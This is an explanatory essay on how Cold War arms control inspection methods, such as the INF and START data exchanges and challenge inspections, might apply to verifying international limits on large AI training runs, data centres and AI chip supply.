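# Cold War Inspection Methods Applied to AI Data Centres and Chip Supply

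## What inspectors of AI training would need to establish

In arms control inspection, one state sends its own people onto another state's territory to check that it is keeping a weapons agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union began doing this on a large scale under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles, and expanded it under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, which limited long-range ones. In recent years researchers have asked whether inspectors could use the same methods to check limits on artificial intelligence, above all on the training of very large AI models. No publicly known agreement gives foreign inspectors access to an AI data centre. Unlike nuclear inspection, which has been practised for decades, AI inspection consists of proposals, prototypes and arguments.

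### Inside an AI data centre

Developers train and run large AI models in data centres, which are warehouses full of computers. These computers use AI chips, which are processors that do very many simple calculations in parallel, as AI models require. Nvidia, an American company, sells the best-known AI chips, while Google and Amazon design their own. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images and building permits, counts a group of buildings as one data centre if they are close together (usually within 10 km), run specialised AI hardware and share an owner or operator, so a single "site" may be a campus with several tenants.

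The largest site in Epoch AI's database is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Its computing hardware has a power capacity of 1,246 megawatts (MW), while the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Its computing capacity is about 1.475 million H100-equivalents, a unit Epoch AI defines as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. The 99 sites in the database have a combined power capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. Some operators no longer wait for the public grid. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reported that the company was building its own 1.2-gigawatt power plant.

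Nearly all of this power turns into heat, so much of the equipment outside the buildings is for cooling. Inside, a network of very fast cables joins the chips. A large training run splits the work across thousands of chips that must continually exchange intermediate results, so chips without such a network are far less useful. The staff on site are mostly guards and technicians who replace failed parts. Researchers can start a training run and watch its progress from another city, so an inspector who interviewed everyone in the building might learn little about what the chips were doing.

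These sites also change quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest go from empty land to a working facility in under two years. Epoch AI also estimates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated 6 November, estimated Colossus 2's capacity at about 946 MW. Any list of chips that two governments exchanged in January would be badly out of date by autumn.

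### Training, inference and compute

Training is the process that produces a model or changes an existing one: the chips work through enormous quantities of text, images or practice tasks and adjust the model's internal numbers as they go. Inference is the running of a finished model, for example to answer a question. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on either. For a training run it is roughly

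compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip at peak × share of peak speed achieved × seconds.

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at peak. Suppose a treaty set its threshold at 10^26 operations, and SpaceXAI gave the whole of Colossus 2 to a single run at 40 percent of peak speed. The site would perform about 6 × 10^20 operations a second and would cross the threshold in about two days. This estimate is rough, and operators often divide a site among many jobs and users, but an inspection schedule would need to account for the possibility that a run could cross the threshold within days.

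Proposed rules usually focus on chips and large sites because these are hard to hide, whereas code and data fit on a disk. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a large training run needs chips, power and coordination on an industrial scale, draws on a concentrated supply chain, and can leave evidence before the model is finished. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) limits its comparison with nuclear treaties to training on very large numbers of specialised chips, because checking looked relatively tractable there. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and judges that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building new checking hardware. It rates the prospects as much worse for AI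 in mobile devices such as weapons.

However, training compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Better algorithms can get the same result from a smaller training run, and models can gain abilities from more computation at inference, without new training. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a simulated cyberattack exercise that no model could complete with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Daley therefore treats a training threshold as a warning indicator that negotiators would have to revise as the technology changed.

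### An example agreement and its four questions

Daley offers a reference case specific enough to test inspection methods against. In it, the United States and China agree to carry out training runs above a set amount of compute on covered chips only if the runs are declared in advance and monitored. Each side may train whatever it likes, without a cap, but gives up the chance to surprise the other.

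National law in each country would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive narrowly specified records, compare them with chip inventories and other evidence, and request managed access when it found a discrepancy. Managed access is a visit under negotiated limits on what inspectors may see, with the host offering other proof for whatever it withholds. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a significant breach and what would follow from one. Daley assumes that both want the warning enough to accept these arrangements. A state that expected a slight lead to bring a lasting monopoly would have little reason to sign, and the system would also need the cooperation of other countries that host chips.

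Such an agreement leaves its inspectors with four things to find out:

1. Are all the chips declared?
2. Where are they?
3. What are they computing?
4. Does anything exist outside the declarations?

Declarations from the leading AI developers would not give inspectors a complete inventory, because those developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Nvidia's sales records would not cover all the rest either. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relays a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a 1-gigawatt site using only Chinese-made chips and had switched part of it on.

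Inspectors would need to know where chips are because chips can be moved. An operator who knew that inspectors were coming could truck chips in to make up a shortfall or out to hide a surplus. A count at one site therefore proves little unless the inspectors know where the other chips were that day.

What the chips compute is the hardest of the four to observe from outside. The same chips can train a model one day and serve customers the next, and a single cluster may run commercial products, permitted research and military work. To establish that a training run stayed under the threshold, a monitor might want to see how the operator had connected the chips, how busy they were, what traffic crossed the network and some of the training job itself. Daley warns that the monitor could also learn from this data how quickly the other state can mobilise computing power and how its best laboratory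 works. A developer might also split one run across several firms or countries, with each piece under the limit, and the monitor would then need to add up records from different owners.

Finding undeclared activity requires a different kind of search, because auditors who test an inventory by following chips onward from the factory will miss chips that never entered the records. Larger sites are easier to find, but a site small enough to be hard to find could still do substantial training. Epoch AI finds sites below about 100 MW harder to locate. At the ratio of chips to power in Colossus 2, a 100 MW site would hold about 118,000 H100-equivalents, which at 40 percent of peak speed would perform 10^26 operations in under four weeks. Whether a hidden site could matter therefore depends heavily on where negotiators set the threshold.

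### Monitoring, verification and how much is enough

Specialists distinguish monitoring from verification. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* defines monitoring as gathering data relevant to an obligation, and verification as a political-level judgment about whether a party is complying. The state that checks is the inspecting side, and the state being checked is the inspected side (technical papers on AI call them the verifier and the prover). In a treaty between equals, each state has both roles.

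The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 report for American legislators, divides the verification process into treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. In the example agreement, the treaty language would have to define a covered chip and specify when two periods of training on the same model count as one run. Without such definitions, inspectors could collect perfect data and still be unable to tell whether anyone had broken the rules. Analysts then compare and interpret the data, and political leaders decide whether the findings amount to compliance and, if not, how to respond.

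States can do much of the monitoring without permission by using national technical means, which are their own satellites, radars and electronic surveillance, operated from outside the other state's territory. The term entered treaty language with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, according to *Verification*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In treaties of that period, the United States and the Soviet Union also promised not to interfere with each other's systems. Epoch AI's database gives some idea of what such means could achieve against data centres, since its researchers rely largely on public satellite images and documents. Where they lack better evidence, they infer a site's power from its visible cooling equipment. Their power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. An intelligence agency can presumably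 do better, but images of cooling equipment do not show whether a data centre is being used for training or inference.

No method catches every violation, so governments have had to define what is good enough. American officials in the 1970s called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Reagan administration thought this too lax and replaced it with "effective verification", which was meant to cover smaller violations too, because a rival breaking minor rules at will would be politically damaging. In practice the two standards were much alike. Paul Nitze, who had advised Reagan on arms control, defended the INF Treaty in 1988 as offering "not perfect confidence, but high confidence". In most later discussion, effective verification means what the two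 standards share, which is detecting a violation that matters early enough to respond.

Deciding which violations matter requires a political judgment that instruments cannot replace. In 1963, Moscow offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and Washington wanted seven. Both figures were political judgments about how much doubt was tolerable. That amount also depends on the stakes. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, observe that missing a tenth of 4,000 warheads is far less serious than missing a tenth of 100. For AI, the timing of detection looks like at least as big a problem as the quantity missed. Daley argues that if a monitor detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the other side learns of the violation too late for the news to serve as a warning. If a run crosses the line two days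 after it starts, a yearly visit is very unlikely to catch it in time.

### Arms control and nuclear safeguards

Writers on AI often borrow from two kinds of nuclear inspection without distinguishing them. *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay by Panda and James McKeon (Panda, 2026), tries to correct this. The first kind, called safeguards, is the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Its inspectors check inside a state that a civilian nuclear programme really is civilian, and they aim to detect in good time any diversion of enough material to matter for a weapon. The second kind, arms control verification, takes place between states, usually rivals, that have agreed on limits and want to know whether the other side is complying.

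Nuclear safeguards and arms control differ in what inspectors look for and in how much intrusion states accept. According to Mayhew and colleagues, safeguards have to establish that a state's declaration is complete as well as correct, and states accept a good deal of access to that end. The secrets at risk are mostly commercial. Arms control inspectors deal mainly with declared weapons, and because the secrets at risk are military, the inspected side typically forbids whatever the treaty does not expressly allow.

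Safeguards came to emphasise completeness after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 exposed a gap in inspections. Before the 1990s, IAEA inspectors had concentrated on declared material at declared sites. Baker found that the strongest system in each family of nuclear agreements (safeguards, arms limits and test bans) had no known major failures, while weaker forerunners had missed serious violations. The strongest systems may also have missed violations that nobody discovered.

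The example agreement resembles both arms control and IAEA safeguards. Two rivals would inspect each other, as in arms control, and some of the buildings would contain military secrets. But the agreement would cover a civilian industry spread across a whole country, with lawful uses for nearly all of its equipment, which is closer to what the IAEA inspects. Inspectors would need something close to the completeness of safeguards while following the secrecy rules of an arms treaty, and neither tradition has a ready-made way to do both.

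The INF and START treaties nevertheless had workable ways to answer similar questions about missiles. They relied first on a data exchange, in which each side declared what it held and where, then updated the list through regular reports and notifications. Baseline inspections checked the initial list. Under continuous portal monitoring, resident inspectors and sensors at a plant's exits checked what left, so inspectors did not have to go inside. Short-notice inspections sent teams to declared sites with only hours of warning. A challenge inspection is one that a side demands because it suspects a violation, possibly at an undeclared site; START allowed a restricted form at "suspect sites". Mayhew and colleagues stress that none of these methods was reliable alone and that negotiators designed them to make up for one another's weaknesses. The comparison with AI is weakest for computation,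 because an operator can replace the program on a chip in seconds, while changing a missile's warheads requires a crew.

| Question about AI training | Counterpart for missiles | Cold War practice |
|---|---|---|
| Are all the chips declared? | Is every missile on the list? | Data exchange, baseline inspections, continuous portal monitoring |
| Where are they? | Are the missiles at their declared sites? | Notifications of movements, national technical means, short-notice inspections |
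| What are they computing? | How many warheads does this missile carry, and what can it do? | Warhead inspections on randomly chosen missiles, shared data from test flights |
| Does anything exist outside the declarations? | Are there hidden missiles or plants? | National technical means, suspect-site inspections |

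## How governments came to admit foreign inspectors

Most of the methods in the INF and START treaties required a state to let a rival's officials onto its territory. The Soviet Union refused almost any form of this for forty years, then reversed its policy between the summer of 1986 and the end of 1987. During the same period the United States, which had called for inspection since 1946, began to ask for less of it.

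### Inspection as espionage, 1946–1963

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or control all dangerous atomic work, its inspectors would have free access, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was running. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded by proposing to ban the bomb first. The Otago Daily Times (1946) reported his argument that sovereignty was a cornerstone of the United Nations and that interfering with it would threaten the whole organisation. According to another press report, *Soviet's Proposal*, he wanted nations to punish violators within their own borders.

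Moscow soon formally accepted inspection. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that his side looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November 1946 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved. But these bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In August 1945 Stalin had also launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev privately told an aide to Baruch that his government wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside", according to a history from OSTI, an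 information office of the American energy department. The appeal to sovereignty therefore also protected a weapons programme, and better-drafted inspection rules would probably not have changed Moscow's answer.

American officials also had doubts. In a State Department (1946) telegram, the embassy in Moscow discussed proposing "unhampered inspection" of military establishments and arms production. It thought Soviet acceptance would be welcome and a refusal would expose the Soviets. But it could not judge how the American public would react to such a proposal, given the United States' own defence plans.

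At Geneva in 1955, President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would let each other inspect their nuclear facilities and launch pads from the air. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev refused, according to the State Department's history of the U-2 affair. He regarded the offer as a spying scheme. The United States then used U-2 aircraft to photograph Soviet territory without permission, until Soviet forces shot one down in 1960. No American president revived the idea of Open Skies until 1989, according to FAS's *Open Skies*.

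In July 1962, the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, tried to interest Khrushchev, who was still complaining about the U-2, in a compromise. Under this "zonal" plan, a state would open its territory to inspectors in proportion to the share of its weapons it had given up. Khrushchev replied that he had a limited number of rocket bases, that the Americans knew where they were, and that they could easily arrange to inspect them all. He added that nobody could check a cut of 30 percent without first learning the total. In a telegram printed in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on these talks, Thompson concluded that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that Washington wanted to locate his missiles, but that "probably more important he wants to conceal his relative weakness". This was one ambassador's interpretation, but if it was right, promises about the inspectors' conduct could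 not have helped, because even an honest inspector would have seen the weakness.

### Three inspections or seven

The talks on a nuclear test ban came closest to an agreement. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the West wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. In December 1962 Khrushchev accepted two or three visits a year. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) offered in return to accept any reasonable precaution against inspectors spying on their way to a site, so long as they could confirm that they had reached the right place and examine it freely.

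Some of the remaining disputes were about where inspectors could go. Khrushchev wanted to confine visits to earthquake zones, but Kennedy thought that a tremor where earthquakes were rare would be the most suspicious. Kennedy conceded that one might occur near a sensitive military installation and said only that the two sides could work out some arrangement. They also disagreed about how many visits the Americans had suggested. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator had hinted at two to four a year, but the negotiator recalled saying eight to ten, down from an earlier demand for twelve to twenty.

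By April 1963 the United States and Britain had lowered their demand to seven inspections a year. A joint letter from Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), described a second deadlock, over what to settle first. The Soviet Union wanted to fix the quota before the procedures, while the West would not fix a number until it knew what an inspection would consist of. Kennedy and Macmillan suggested a pool of visits that either side could draw on over several years. A newspaper report of the time, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put the pool at thirty visits over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

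Khrushchev instead withdrew the offer. In a statement quoted in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21* (1963), he blamed the failure of earlier talks on Western demands for "large-scale inspection of our territory". On 15 July he told the American envoy Averell Harriman that he would permit no inspection at all, according to a State Department *Editorial Note*. Harriman repeated that his government did not intend to spy, but saw little value in a long argument, according to the State Department's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. On 25 July the negotiators initialled a treaty that left underground testing legal but banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could be detected without inspectors.

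### What satellites could count

The next agreements also left out what only inspectors could have checked. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced limits on long-range weapons in 1972 and 1979, both of which relied on satellites and other national technical means for verification. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, explained that negotiators counted launchers rather than warheads because a satellite could in theory see a launcher, while counting the warheads on a missile required the on-site inspection that Moscow refused. In 1987, by Dewey's account, the United States still did not know whether the largest Soviet missile carried ten warheads, fourteen, or more.

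Mobile missiles were harder to count by satellite. The Soviet SS-20, the main target of the later INF Treaty, was about 17 metres long and would fit in a tunnel or a moderately sized building. American analysts counted its canisters and shelters from satellite images, but had to guess how many spare missiles went with each launcher. The Americans also took about 18 months to notice a large radar that the Soviets were building in Siberia, in breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defence, because they did not know to point satellites there. Dewey chose these examples to argue for stricter verification, but the difficulty was real. An AI agreement that relied on satellites alone would have to limit buildings and power supplies, which might not be a fair guide to training.

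### Stockholm and the Soviet change of course

The first breakthrough came in talks about troop exercises, where the military secrets at stake were smaller. From 1984, thirty-five states met in Stockholm to agree on ways to make a surprise attack in Europe less likely, such as announcing large manoeuvres in advance. NATO wanted the right to inspect, which the Soviet side opposed. By the summer of 1986, Britain and West Germany were preparing compromises on inspection.

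Kosaka's *Overcoming the Second Cold War* describes how Mikhail Gorbachev, who had led the Soviet Union since March 1985, settled the question of inspection at a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, on 26 June 1986. He took the unusual step of inviting his Stockholm negotiator, Oleg Grinevski, and backed him against the chief of the general staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev. In late August Akhromeyev himself travelled to Stockholm to announce that the Soviet Union would accept inspection. He spoke in civilian dress as deputy defence minister and then put on his uniform to answer questions from the press, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*.

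The *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986), negotiated under the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE), gave every participating state the right to demand an inspection if it doubted that another was following the rules. The receiving state could dispute the reasons for a request but could not delay the visit by doing so. It had to reply within 24 hours and admit the team within 36 hours of the request. The inspectors could bring their own maps, cameras and binoculars, and could survey the area from the ground, the air or both.

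These rights were limited. A team had at most four members, always had an escort, and had to finish within 48 hours of reaching the area. It could not enter defence installations, ships, military vehicles or other restricted points, although the host had to keep such areas small and could not use them to hide an exercise. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year from all the other participants combined, or more than one from the same country. Khrushchev had also offered at most three in 1963.

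The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* called this the first time the Soviet Union had accepted automatic inspection of conventional forces deep in its territory. Lundin, writing later about the conference, notes that military establishments in several countries, not only the Soviet Union, had resisted, and that with so few inspections the advance was mainly one of principle. President Reagan said that these rules were very different from what a treaty reducing forces would need, but would give both sides some practice (Reagan Library, 1986).

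### The United States trims its demands

Washington's opening position on medium-range missiles was much more ambitious and included challenge inspections of factories and missile sites at 24 hours' notice. According to Time's 1987 report on the change of policy, some American hard-liners liked the demand because they expected Moscow to reject it. A similar calculation had produced the treaty's central idea, which was to eliminate all such missiles on both sides. Gottemoeller (2007), in *Looking Back*, recounts that Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who proposed this, thought the Soviets would never agree to it.

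By the summer of 1987 Gorbachev had agreed to eliminate the missiles worldwide, and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was proposing very strict inspection of missile sites, factories and chemical weapons installations. American agencies now had to consider Soviet teams arriving at American plants. The FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies objected. Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association told Time that nobody had thought seriously about what would happen if the Soviets used the same rights in America. A Pentagon official said the idea of Soviet inspectors in a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall".

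On 24 August the Reagan administration presented a smaller set of demands, which Dewey lists. It kept the data exchange, the baseline inspections and the right to watch missiles being destroyed. It now sought short-notice visits to only a handful of sites chosen in advance, instead of to all facilities. It dropped resident monitoring of factories and short-notice visits to sites in Europe. Conservatives protested that the new terms would not stop the Soviets from cheating. The administration answered that a worldwide ban would leave no working factories or launch sites to inspect.

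The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987 allowed more inspection than the August position had. It provided for resident inspectors at one plant on each side (Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah) and for Soviet visits to American bases in Western Europe. It did not restore the general right to search undeclared places.

Paul Nitze defended that omission a week later at the National Press Club in Washington, in a speech filed with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He admitted that the Soviets might be able to hide a missile on their territory. He said that only "anytime, anywhere inspections" that the host could not refuse would offer any hope of ruling this out, and that giving Soviet inspectors the same right in the United States was not in America's interest.

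He then argued that the country could do without such a right. The Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the United States detecting it, and a missile force without testing, training or maintenance would have little military value. START would need more verification because it would limit missiles instead of banning them, so an inspector who found one would still have to determine whether it was within the limit. Moscow had already agreed in principle to suspect-site inspections and wider monitoring of factories for that treaty.

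Nitze was trying to persuade the Senate to approve the INF Treaty, so he had reason to play down what it lacked. His argument is sound for missiles but applies poorly to AI, because a developer can use a finished model without doing anything as visible as a test flight. The example agreement is also closer to START than to INF, since it would not ban large training runs.

### Private plants and the Constitution

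Inspection on American soil also raised a legal problem. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that even federal safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a private workplace if the owner objects. A treaty cannot set aside constitutional rights, so if Soviet inspectors had demanded entry to a private factory that no one had named beforehand, the owner could have gone to court.

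The INF Treaty largely avoided this problem because it listed its inspection sites. Most belonged to the armed forces, and the government could arrange access in advance with the few companies involved. For example, Hercules, the defence contractor that ran the plant at Magna, had good reason to cooperate with the government, its main customer.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 could not work that way, because it covers a large civilian industry and allows challenge inspections at undeclared sites. Its text therefore lets a state take account of its constitutional obligations on property and searches when deciding how much access to give. In approving the convention in 1997, the Senate required the government to obtain a warrant whenever an owner refused entry. A routine visit needed only an administrative warrant, which is fairly easy to get, but a challenge inspection needed a criminal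 warrant based on probable cause.

AI inspections would look more like the chemical case, since private companies own most large American data centres. Routine visits to declared sites seem manageable. Congress could require operators of covered clusters to admit inspectors, and courts have allowed searches without a warrant in some closely regulated trades, such as firearms dealing. A surprise visit to an undeclared warehouse would be harder because a judge would want evidence, and the best evidence might be intelligence the other government did not want to reveal.

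### Consent from the host countries

The INF Treaty had only two parties, but many of the missiles it covered were in other countries. According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, all nine operating bases for the American missiles were in Europe, with four in West Germany, two in Britain, and one each in Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. The United States could not, on its own authority, allow Soviet officers to enter them.

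*The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012) describes how the governments solved this. On 11 December 1987, three days after the treaty was signed, the American secretary of state and ministers from the five countries met in Brussels and signed a Basing Country Agreement, which provided a legal basis for Soviet inspections in those countries. Each of the five then exchanged diplomatic notes with Moscow. The Soviet Union made a nearly identical agreement with East Germany and Czechoslovakia, which exchanged notes with Washington. The first Soviet inspections in Western Europe took place on 4 July 1988, at two bases in West Germany.

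The arrangement covered only missiles that belonged to the two superpowers. West Germany owned 72 older Pershing IA missiles, and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to require their destruction. The United States insisted on keeping the treaty bilateral. Chancellor Helmut Kohl resolved the dispute by promising to destroy the missiles unilaterally, and INF inspectors did not verify that he had done so. The treaty's inspections also excluded missiles owned by Soviet allies.

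Daley thinks an AI agreement would need the cooperation of countries that host data centres, and both missile cases have parallels there. An American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates would be in roughly the position of an American missile base in Italy, and the host could consent to inspections in much the same way. A data centre that the Emirates owned would be more like the German Pershings, because a treaty between Washington and Beijing would not bind its owner. But a Chinese or American developer might rent its chips from abroad, which no foreign customer could do with a Pershing.

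Chip factories are a harder case because TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, makes most of them in Taiwan. China claims the island and does not recognise its government, so the two seem unlikely to exchange diplomatic notes as the Soviet Union and West Germany did. A third country or an international body might be able to send inspectors instead, but the INF Treaty offers no model for that. The five European host countries were also American allies that had wanted an agreement for years. Countries that have spent heavily to attract data centres may see less benefit in admitting inspectors.

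### Explaining the change

Gorbachev's leadership best explains why the Soviet Union accepted foreign inspectors. His general staff still opposed inspection in June 1986, and he overruled it. Bohlen and colleagues, all former American officials, add that he wanted calmer relations abroad so that he could reform the system at home. Leadership explains the American change of position less well, since Reagan was president both when the United States demanded inspections almost everywhere and when it dropped that demand.

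Gorbachev also had less to hide than Khrushchev. If Thompson was right, inspection in 1962 would have revealed that the Soviet Union was behind. By 1988 it was ahead in the weapons under discussion, with 1,846 missiles subject to the INF Treaty against 846 American ones, according to Richter. This may have made openness easier to accept, although no Soviet document cited here gives it as a reason. If it did, that is a bad sign for AI, because a government that believed it was behind could have the same motive for secrecy as Khrushchev.

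Reciprocity gave Moscow the same inspection rights in America that it granted at home, which the Baruch Plan had not done in any meaningful way while only one country had the bomb. It also made the American agencies consider what their own proposal would let Soviet inspectors do in the United States, and they did not like it. The treaty's narrow scope made the smaller inspection package defensible. Gottemoeller observes that a worldwide ban on the missiles was easier to verify than a limit would have been, because inspectors did not have to work out how many were allowed.

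Limits on access also did much to persuade governments to admit inspectors. In Stockholm, and again in the INF Treaty, the two sides fixed where inspectors could go, how many could come and how long they could stay. Each side could therefore accept inspectors who might spy, as long as it believed that an escorted team at an agreed place would not learn too much. Kennedy had offered similar limits in 1962 without success, which suggests that they help only when the host already has a reason to agree.

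Moscow dropped the broadest of its original objections, that foreign inspection was incompatible with sovereignty, and gave up the right to refuse an inspection that met the agreed terms. The European host countries consented, and American lawyers found ways to work within the Constitution. Both sides still feared espionage, so the negotiators kept inspectors away from most places. For undeclared sites, Washington accepted weaker terms in the INF Treaty than it had first demanded, relying on satellites and on Nitze's argument that a few hidden missiles would not matter much.

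## Data exchanges and a register of AI chips

Inspectors under the INF Treaty worked from a list the two governments had exchanged. In a memorandum attached to the treaty, each side stated how many missiles and launchers it had, what they looked like and where it kept them. Without that list, an inspector who counted eleven missiles at a base would not have known whether that was too many. An agreement on AI training would need a similar list of chips, but it would be hundreds or thousands of times longer and would change every day.

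### The INF memorandum

The memorandum described both forces as of 1 November 1987, five weeks before the signing. The memorandum also included site diagrams and photographs, according to the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988), the package that Reagan sent to the Senate for approval.

The treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988. Both sides updated the list, and inspectors spent July and August on baseline inspections of the declared bases and support sites. These inspections had to happen early because every later figure was an adjustment to the opening one. If the Soviet Union had left 100 missiles off the first list and then reported every later movement honestly, the total would still have been 100 too low.

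Each government then had to notify the other whenever it moved a missile or launcher, or anything else on the list changed. The messages went through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two countries had agreed in September 1987 to set up. Every six months each side also sent a complete update.

Until it destroyed its missiles, each side could keep them only at declared places or in transit between them, and no journey could last more than 25 days. Under this rule, a satellite photograph of an SS-20 at an unlisted place would have been evidence of a violation even if nobody in Washington knew how many SS-20s existed. To help the satellites, the Soviet Union also had to open the roofs of its SS-25 garages at short notice, up to six times a year. The SS-25 was a permitted missile whose first stage looked like that of the SS-20.

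A missile normally came off the list only when its owner destroyed it by an agreed method, such as burning, crushing or flattening, at a designated site that inspectors could visit. The treaty had separate rules for missiles lost or destroyed by accident.

### START I and New START

START I was in force from December 1994 to December 2009, so its lists had to stay accurate for fifteen years. It kept the six-monthly updates and added unique identifiers, which were serial numbers that the owner applied and inspectors could read, for missiles carried on mobile launchers, the hardest to track. New START, in force from February 2011, extended identifiers to every long-range missile and heavy bomber. Inspectors could now find a violation at a base even when the count was correct, if a missile's serial number was unlisted or was listed for another location.

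New START required the two sides to exchange databases within 45 days of the treaty taking effect and allowed inspections from the sixtieth day. Each side sent an update about seven months in, and every six months after that. By early 2023 they had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, according to the State Department. That is about six a day over twelve years, for forces that the treaty limited to 800 launchers and bombers on each side.

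The system broke down before New START expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, although it said it would keep to the numerical limits. The United States later withheld most of its data in response. The treaty's expiry on 5 February 2026 ended the binding limits of 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also ended the duty to send data and notifications, the right to 18 inspections a year and the promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites. Each country can still photograph the other's silos, but it has no treaty right to be told which missile is in which silo, or how many warheads each missile carries.

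### The dispute over the SS-20 count

The Soviet Union declared 650 SS-20s, and in early 1988 American agencies disagreed about whether to believe it. The New York City Tribune, a conservative newspaper, described the quarrel in an article that the CIA kept, and relied largely on unnamed officials. By its account the estimates were as follows:

| Source | SS-20 missiles |
|---|---|
| CIA and State Department, 1987 | 550–600 |
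| Soviet declaration | 650 |
| CIA and State Department, revised | 700 |
| Draft National Intelligence Estimate, 1988 | 950 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | 1,000–1,200 |

The CIA and the State Department's estimate had been embarrassingly low, and they raised it after seeing the declaration. The DIA, the Pentagon's intelligence service, assumed at least one spare missile for each launcher, and much of the dispute was about whether that assumption was right.

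The newspaper reported that the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, asked the DIA's director, Leonard Perroots, to lower his figure, and that Perroots refused because no new intelligence contradicted it. One source said Perroots had received an order and a warning that he might be blamed if the treaty failed. Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading opponent, used an earlier DIA estimate to accuse the Soviets of already hiding between 165 and 300 missiles. He also wanted the Senate to delay its work on the treaty until it had an adequate official report on verification.

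The administration never publicly settled the number. Carlucci repeated Nitze's argument that hidden missiles would soon lose their military value. His predecessor, Caspar Weinberger, told Helms that he did not know whether the extra missiles existed, but still supported the treaty. The Senate approved it in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5. The Soviet Union destroyed 654 SS-20s, and no one has since found a hidden force of them. The low estimates were probably about right, but the senators could not have known that when they voted. They accepted a possible error of several hundred missiles because they thought it would not matter much.

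### A register of AI chips

The AI counterpart of the memorandum would be a register listing the serial number, type, owner and site of every covered chip. No such international register exists. In Daley's example agreement, the joint secretariat would be the natural body to keep one.

A register of what owners chose to report would be of little use unless it could be compared with records that other companies and agencies keep for their own purposes. Chip factories and testing firms know how many working chips were made. Sellers know their first buyers, customs offices record shipments across borders, and recyclers can certify what they have destroyed. If customs papers show that a server left Singapore and the register still lists it there, someone has failed to report a movement. If the same serial number appears in two places, one of the entries is wrong or one of the chips has a false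 identity.

The basic sum is simple:

unexplained chips = chips made − chips declared − chips documented as scrapped

Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation for plutonium and call the remainder "material unaccounted for". A large plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent could lose 80 kg without anyone being sure, while the IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb. Inspectors can count chips one by one, so a shortage would come from bad paperwork, theft or concealment rather than measurement error.

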